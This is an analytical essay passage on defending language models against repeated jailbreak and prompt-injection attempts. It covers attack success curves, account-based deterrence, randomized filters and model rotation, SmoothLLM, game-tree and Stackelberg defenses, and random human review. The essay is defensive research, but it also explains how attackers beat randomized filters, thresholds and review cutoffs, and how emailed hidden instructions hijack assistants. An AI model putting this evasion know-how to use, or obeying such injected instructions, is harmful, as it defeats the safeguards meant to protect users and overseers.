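In other ways the swarm test was easier for the attacker than real misuse would be. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini. They also chose goals that were harmless but unrelated to the user's task. For example, the attacker had to get an assistant that had just booked a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure. They wanted to measure only whether the model follows an outsider's instructions, and a model that would otherwise follow them may refuse if the action is harmful.

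In a smaller test with harmful goals and Google's filters switched on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with up to 25 queries per goal and reached 6 of 80 goals (7.5 percent). The same attacker had reached 89 percent against the same target with harmless goals, no filters and 150 queries. Because all three conditions changed, the comparison can't show which mattered most.

### Easy goals and hard ones

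If each of Shade's attempts on Fable 5.1 had the same 2.05 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in 98 percent of scenarios. The actual figure was 45 percent. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives 54 percent, and the actual figure was 28 percent. The successes must have been concentrated in the easier scenarios, while in others all 200 attempts failed.

An older attack shows the same unevenness. Best-of-N jailbreaking, introduced in 2024, sends a model many altered versions of one request until one gets through. A follow-up study, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), uses a formula in which each goal has its own chance of success. The share of goals reached after *N* attempts is

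1 − B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function from statistics, and α and β describe how the chances vary from goal to goal. If α is 1 and β is 19, the average chance is 5 percent and the formula simplifies to *N* / (*N* + 19). A hundred attempts then reach 84 percent of goals, compared with 99.4 percent if all goals were equally hard.

For large *N*, the share of goals that attackers have not achieved after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α). Ten times as many attempts reduce that share to about a tenth of its previous value if α = 1, and to about a third if α = 0.5.

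Even this curve didn't fit the data. Success was still rising at 100 attempts, but a large share of the goals had never been broken, so the study assumed that a fixed share would never break. The curve still didn't fit the other goals, because some broke on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely. Forecasts for thousands of attempts are therefore unreliable. A goal with a 1 percent chance of breaking per attempt has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts, and the test then can't distinguish it from a goal that would never break.

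Limiting attempts seems to help most with models that are already hard to break. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), ten attempts per goal were enough to reach every goal on Qwen3 8B and 96 percent on Llama 3.1 70B, both older models with published weights. A limit would have to be well below ten to protect them. Stronger models needed more attempts, so the same limit would stop more attacks on them.

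More attempts also create more chances to mistake a failure for a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how quickly these errors add up when an automatic judge checks every reply. A judge that wrongly reports success for 1 percent of failed attempts has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand for this reason. In one of their tests, the attacking program had learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase, so those scores were not evidence of how well the defense worked. An attacker who uses an automatic judge has the same problem, particularly if he wants dangerous instructions that he can't check himself.

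### What a failed attempt costs

A hijacker who fails may die or go to prison, while a failed query costs a few cents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. An attempt with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore costs 2.8 cents, and 200 attempts cost $5.60. The attacker must also pay for any model that writes his prompts, but FAR.AI found that breaking a leading model can still cost less than $300.

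The developer can make repeated attempts riskier by watching accounts. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, partly because repeated attempts raise a real attacker's chance of detection. The developer can't see attempts that someone makes on a downloaded model. But in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, practicing on an older model barely helped the strongest attacker. It learned most from queries to the target itself, which a developer can record.

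OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include refusals, filters and a search for abuse after the fact. OpenAI has also improved how they use context from a user's other conversations, and it treats accounts it considers higher risk more cautiously. A suspicious attempt can make the defense stricter the next time the same account tries, whereas in the airport models every attacker faces the same odds however often he has failed. Stricter treatment is a mild penalty compared with arrest, and an attacker can escape it by opening a new account if the developer doesn't recognize him.

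In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the median successful injection took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. If a jailbreak took as many queries and a developer closed every account after three refusals, an attacker would need between 5 and 37 accounts. Getting them would be a nuisance if an account required only an email address, and a serious obstacle if each one required a different verified person.

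Such a strict rule would also affect honest users. A refusal is weak evidence of bad intent, whereas police who find drugs in a car at a checkpoint have evidence of an offense. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1 block some harmless and borderline requests because it chose a wide safety margin. The wider the margin, the less fair it is for a developer to punish a user for a single refusal.

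Anthropic vets some users. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 without some of its safeguards. A vetted organization has more to lose if it is caught, because it risks its reputation and valuable access. Vetting doesn't increase the consequences of failure for someone who attacks Fable through an ordinary account, although he does face the stronger safeguards.

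Closing accounts is even less effective against prompt injection, because the attacker may not need an account. In an example from Anthropic, an attacker sends the same email with hidden instructions to a thousand people whose assistants read their inboxes. If an assistant resists, the failed attempt happens in the recipient's account, and the attacker loses only one email. At the 0.1 percent success rate for a single stored attack on Fable 5.1, a thousand emails would produce one success on average. But many of the assistants might run the same model, which would make it more likely that the attacker gets either no successes or many.

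## Randomized and leader-follower defenses built for machine-learning models

Filters are software, so they are far easier to randomize than police patrols. Researchers proposed doing this years before chatbots were common, first for spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers, and some took their mathematics directly from airport patrol software. They kept running into the same two problems: an input that fools one model often fools the others, and an attacker who can try again loses little when the randomly chosen model blocks an attempt.

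### Randomized spam filters

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) cite the software that randomizes airport patrols and air marshal schedules, and ask whether a spam filter should also be random. Their defender has two filters and picks one at random for each message. The attacker studies her past decisions and builds a copy of the filter to practice on. If she always uses the same filter, he can copy it as closely as he likes, because he can efficiently learn from her decisions any rule that she could efficiently learn from data. No single copy can match two filters that disagree, so if she uses each half the time and they disagree on 10 percent of messages, his best copy is wrong 5 percent of the time.

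The best probabilities for choosing between two filters depend on how the attacker works. If he writes a message to beat one particular filter, it gets through when the defender chooses that filter. It also gets through when she chooses the other, unless the two filters disagree about it. He will target whichever filter she uses more, so she does best by choosing each with equal probability, however accurate each one is. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of messages, he then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. If he tampers with messages indiscriminately, she should usually use only the more accurate filter.

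Randomizing between filters can gain the defender very little, even against a targeted attack. Two filters that are each wrong on 2 percent of messages can disagree on at most 4 percent, so an attacker who targets one of them still succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that a message built to beat one filter is no more likely than an ordinary message to make the two disagree, which may be too pessimistic. But a message that beats both filters succeeds whichever one is used. More accurate filters agree more often, so randomizing between them helps even less. In tests on emails from the company Enron, randomizing made the filters harder to copy, but this advantage faded as the filters learned from more data.

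Lisý et al. (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, kept one detector and randomized how suspicious an input must look to raise an alarm. An attacker can stay just below a fixed threshold, but a random one forces him to weaken his attack or risk detection. In the paper's network intrusion examples, randomizing the threshold substantially lowered the defender's expected loss. In *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015), Vorobeychik and Li extended their own work by adding operational constraints to randomized decisions and using learning to infer what attackers prefer.

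### Drawing among neural networks

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) copied the airport method most closely. It used the optimization program behind DOBSS to choose randomly among neural networks that classify images. The defender serves honest users, who want accurate answers, and faces attackers, who know the odds of each network being chosen and alter images slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

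In one test, three networks of different designs read handwritten digits, and the attacker had three attacks, one built for each network. The table shows how often each attack caused an error.

| | Attack built for A | Attack built for B | Attack built for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A alone | 88% | 52% | 25% |
| Network B alone | 64% | 98% | 62% |
| Network C alone | 64% | 76% | 90% |
| Even draw | 72% | 75% | 59% |
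| Computed odds (27% A, 6% B, 67% C) | 71% | 71% | 71% |

As with the two gates, the computed odds make the attacker's options equally good. His best result falls from 88 percent against network A alone to 75 percent against an even draw and 71 percent against the computed odds. The improvement is modest because each attack also works on networks it wasn't built for. If each attack had fooled only its own network, the best odds would have held him to about 31 percent. Sengupta and colleagues recognize this overlap as the limiting factor and leave open how to build networks with different weaknesses.

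With six larger networks and ordinary photographs, the random draw classified 42 percent of altered images correctly, compared with about 20 percent for most of the networks alone. Choosing the odds carefully can also matter. For digit networks trained to resist attacks, the published error rates imply that choosing among them with equal odds would fail 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for always using the best network and 16 percent for using the best odds. However, the error rates for the strongest attack come from only 20 images.

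*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticizes defenses that randomly pick one of three to six known networks because they rely entirely on the attacker not knowing which one will be picked. An attacker may be able to build a single image that fools them all. The paper instead proposes running a set of locally generated networks together, which also makes it possible to detect an attack.

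*StratDef* (2022) applied the idea to malware detection. It selects a different group of models for each level of threat and computes the probability of using each model with a Bayesian Stackelberg solver. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) attacked both systems and two other defenses that change over time. In their harder test, the attacker saw only whether the defense classified a program as malicious and didn't know that it switched between models. The attacker added features of harmless programs to the malware until it passed, which for most defenses took fewer than 100 to 150 queries on average.

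MTDeep gave minimal protection. Malware that evaded it once evaded it on all 100 submissions, so choosing a model at random no longer made any difference. Rashid and Such attribute results like this to the way the defenses switch between models or to models that are too alike. StratDef did better on some data, letting through only about 20 percent of the malware in one collection of Android apps. On two other collections, malware that had evaded StratDef did so again on about 54 percent of submissions, so an attacker would often need only a second or third try.

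### Attackers who average over the draws

An attacker who can run the defended model himself doesn't need to predict its random choices. Suppose a defense applies a random change to each image before classifying it. The attacker can try many such changes on his own computer and adjust the image until it fools the model on average. Lucas and colleagues recount how this attack defeated a defense whose designers had credited its strength to randomness. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues generalized the attack into a method called Expectation over Transformation.

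Lucas and colleagues also rebuilt three randomized defenses so that they used the same random numbers every time. Two of them resisted attack about as well as before. The third, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it, classified 88 percent of attacked images correctly with new noise each time and 67 percent with fixed noise. Rotating through three fixed noise patterns restored accuracy to 88 percent. Most of the protection therefore came from the cleaning, although a little variation helped against that particular attack.

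These results apply to attackers who can see the model's inner workings. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier evidence that randomness does help against attackers who can only send queries, which is all that most people attacking a commercial chatbot can do. A likely reason is that random results are harder to learn from. If one wording succeeds 5 percent of the time and another 10 percent, an attacker who sees only success or failure needs roughly 430 attempts with each to tell reliably which is better. But he may not need to know, since a single success with either is enough. Language models also already vary their replies at random, so attackers have had to cope with some of this noise.

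### Random edits to a prompt

SmoothLLM, a defense from 2023, brought randomization to language models. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly inserts or replaces characters in each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote. According to *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026), this can work because many jailbreaks fail after small changes to their text, while a harmless question usually survives a few typos. A related defense, SemanticSmooth, uses paraphrases instead of misspelled copies.

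The majority vote amplifies whatever each copy is more likely to do. If each of 11 copies has a 30 percent chance of giving harmful help, a majority does so only about 8 percent of the time. If each copy has a 70 percent chance, a majority does so 92 percent of the time, so the defense makes things worse. Jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of odd characters should fall into the first group, while those that depend on a persuasive story may fall into the second, because the story still makes sense with typos. If each try gets new random edits, an attack with an 8 percent chance per try has about a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

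*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, January 2026) tested SmoothLLM against an automated attacker that could read the replies and adapt over up to ten turns, but had no access to the model's internals or hidden instructions. Across five models from 2024 and 2025, the average attack success rate was 92 percent with no defense and 85 percent with SmoothLLM. Adding a fixed safety reminder to the conversation instead, which needs no extra copies of the prompt, lowered the rate to 80 percent. SmoothLLM was designed for single prompts, and the test applied its edits only to the latest message, so another version might do better.

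Reš and colleagues replaced the random edits with a fixed rule. They used a search program to try different ways of inserting punctuation into prompts and kept the rule that best reduced harmful answers. They then tested the rule against 22 types of jailbreak on 33 models with published weights. On a scale where 10 means full compliance with the harmful request, the most common score fell from 10 to 2. The average score for answers to harmless questions fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35. Compared with three other defenses, one of which makes random edits, the rule had the best combined score for safety and usefulness in 73 percent of model-attack pairings.

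The attacker in this test knew nothing about the defense, and all the jailbreaks were written in advance. Reš and colleagues don't claim that the rule would work against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it.

### Rotating instructions, filters or models

A developer could also randomize the safety instructions that surround a user's prompt, or pick a filter or model at random for each query. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how well either method defends a language model. Li and colleagues used the same wording for the safety reminder in all their tests, and the clearest evidence on switching models comes from the malware detectors.

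The results on digit networks suggest that rotation helps only if a prompt that beats one option usually fails against the others. Such failures may be more common among language models than among those networks, since old jailbreaks often fail on new models. But the options also need to be about equally strong. In the agent-swarm tests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Drawing evenly between them would send half of the attacker's queries to the weaker model, so a developer with one clearly stronger model would do better to use it every time.

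### A game tree for a conversation

Two recent models keep the order of play from the patrol games but don't randomize the defender's choice. In the model by Han and Zhu, a conversation is a tree of possible prompts and replies. At each step, the defender can answer, refuse or redirect the user to something safer, and she chooses by working backward from how the attacker could respond. A redirection that looks safe may still be a mistake. In their example, a user asks the language model to play a robot that knows about explosives. The language model declines but offers a safety tip instead, and the user's next question builds on that tip.

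There are too many possible prompts to search the full tree, so Han and Zhu built a "Purple Agent" that explores part of it by simulating the attacker's next moves. The agent stores every prompt that has led to a jailbreak, in the real conversation or in simulation, and blocks new prompts that are very close in meaning to a stored one.

In 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, an automated search found an average of 79 successful jailbreaks without the defense and 39 with it. In 100 rounds, the average fell from 36 to 23 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only from 34 to 27 for Llama 3.1 70B. Halving the number of successes helps much more against an attacker who needs a steady supply of harmful answers than against one who needs a single answer. The search also did not try to learn the blocking rule and avoid it.

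The Purple Agent also needs a way to detect successful jailbreaks, because those are what it stores in memory. A developer who could detect them immediately could withhold the reply, so the memory is more useful when detection is slow or expensive, for example because a person has to read the conversation. Han and Zhu take the small number of blocked prompts as a sign that honest users would notice little, but they report no test with honest users.

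### Paying to find and repair weaknesses

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender commits to a budget instead of a set of probabilities. She spends it on finding weaknesses before attackers do and repairing those that attackers find first.

They begin by asking whether repeated testing can ever finish the job. Suppose *N* attacks work against a system. In every round, each attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being found, every attack found is repaired, and repairs last. A given attack then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding this up over all the attacks gives

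P(at least one attack still works after *t* rounds) ≤ *N*(1 − ε)ᵗ

Finishing takes at most *N*/ε rounds on average. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1 percent, the first formula guarantees a 99 percent chance of finishing within 1,146 rounds.

The bound fails if the set of attacks keeps growing, as it may when a model accepts longer conversations or gains new tools. The factor *N* then rises while the other factor falls, and for an infinite set the bound is never informative. Testing can still find each attack eventually, but new ones will have appeared by then, so some attack may always work. If five new attacks appear each round and testing has a 1 percent chance of finding each existing one, the number not yet found levels off at about 500, and an attacker needs only one of them.

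Even a finite set of attacks can take very long to clear if each repair stops only the exact prompt that testers found. If every test picks one of 1,000 attacks at random, finding them all takes about 7,500 tests on average. If those attacks belong to 20 equally large families and one repair stops a whole family, clearing them takes about 72 tests on average. Majumdar and Chavan don't measure how far real repairs generalize, although their conclusions depend heavily on it. They also note that later training can undo earlier repairs.

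The Stackelberg game comes next. The defender chooses how fast she finds weaknesses, *m*, and how fast she repairs a successful break-in, μ. The attacker observes both and decides how much effort to spend searching. If *v* is what he gains per unit of time while a break-in lasts, *r* is how productive his effort is and *c* is what a unit of effort costs him, he gives up when

*m* × μ ≥ *vr* / *c*

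In the example, the right side is 4 and both of the defender's rates start at 1, so the attacker wins the race half the time. Doubling either rate lowers his chance to 29 percent, and doubling both deters him. If searching becomes ten times cheaper, the product of the two rates has to be ten times larger. If searching is free, no budget deters him. The patrol models have the same problem with attackers who lose nothing by failing.

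Deterrence can also cost the defender more than the attacks would. She may then do best to accept some break-ins and spend her money on shortening them. In one comparison, the chance of a break-in was 58 percent whether or not she could pay for faster repair, but paying for it cut the expected duration by more than half. Faster repair suits misuse that continues over time, such as a stolen account or a compromised agent, but works poorly against a request for weapon instructions, because the user still has the instructions after the gap is closed.

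### One filter or both

The patrol models randomize because a guard can't stand at two gates at once, but a developer can run two filters on the same prompt. Suppose filters A and B each miss a different set of jailbreaks and wrongly refuse a different 1 percent of legitimate prompts. An attacker has a prompt that gets past A but not B, and he can submit it as often as he likes.

| Policy | Passes on one try | Passes within ten tries | Honest prompts refused | Filter runs per prompt |
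|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a filter for each try | 50% | 99.9% | 1% | 1 |
| Draw a filter once per account | 50% | 50% | 1% | 1 |
| Run both, refuse if either objects | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2 |

Drawing a new filter each time gives almost no protection here, because the attacker's ten attempts all fail with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Keeping the same filter for an account stops half of such attackers until they open another account. Running both filters stops all of these attackers. A prompt that beats both filters gets through under every policy.

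Running both filters takes twice as much computation as drawing one at random and produces twice as many false refusals. A fairer comparison would allow each policy the same number of false refusals, so each filter in the pair would have to be more lenient than it would be alone and would miss more jailbreaks. But a prompt that beats only one filter will almost certainly get past the random draw if the attacker keeps resubmitting it, so the pair would have to become very lenient before the random draw worked better against a persistent attacker.

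Rashid and Such made a similar comparison in the malware tests with "veto voting", which runs every model and blocks a program if any of them classifies it as malicious. Veto voting was among the hardest defenses to evade, and on one dataset it blocked all the malware prepared on substitute models. But it also blocked more harmless programs than the other defenses did.

### What a developer still has to ration

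Some checks take too much compute to run on every conversation. *SoK* separates jailbreak defenses that need a single pass through the model from those that need several, such as SmoothLLM, which runs the model on many copies of the prompt. If a check takes ten times as much compute as the answer, a developer may want to run it on only a tenth of conversations. The usual solution is to select those conversations with a lighter filter, as Anthropic's two-stage classifiers do, but then any conversation the filter classifies as harmless never gets the full check. Adding some conversations at random partly closes this gap.

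The value of random checks depends on what happens after a detection. Suppose each harmful reply has a 10 percent chance of being caught. If the check only blocks the reply, someone who wants one harmful answer has a 90 percent chance of getting it on the first try and can try again if he fails. If detection also closes his account and he needs 20 harmful answers, his chance of getting them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The threshold that Lisý et al. randomized has the same limitation, since an attacker who can retry without penalty will soon get a lenient threshold.

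Testing before release is also limited, because skilled human testers are few. In one version of their model, Majumdar and Chavan let the defender choose a testing method at random for each round. Suppose automated tests can't find a certain attack, and human testers find it in 10 percent of the rounds they work. If they work one round in 20 on average, the defender has a 0.5 percent chance of finding the attack in each round, and finds it after 200 rounds on average. If they never work, the defender can't find it before an attacker does.

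Human review of accounts is probably the closest match to a patrol. Suppose reviewers can read 500 accounts a day and 20,000 look somewhat suspicious. If they always choose the 500 most suspicious, an attacker who learns to stay just below the cutoff is never reviewed. If they choose the top 300 and draw the other 200 at random from the rest, each remaining account has about a 1 percent chance of review per day and a 27 percent chance over a month. There seem to be no published trials of review at such odds for chatbot accounts, and a review deters only people who would mind losing the account. But the attacker can't see the draw, and unlike a refusal, a review that finds nothing gives him no information about how to avoid the next one.
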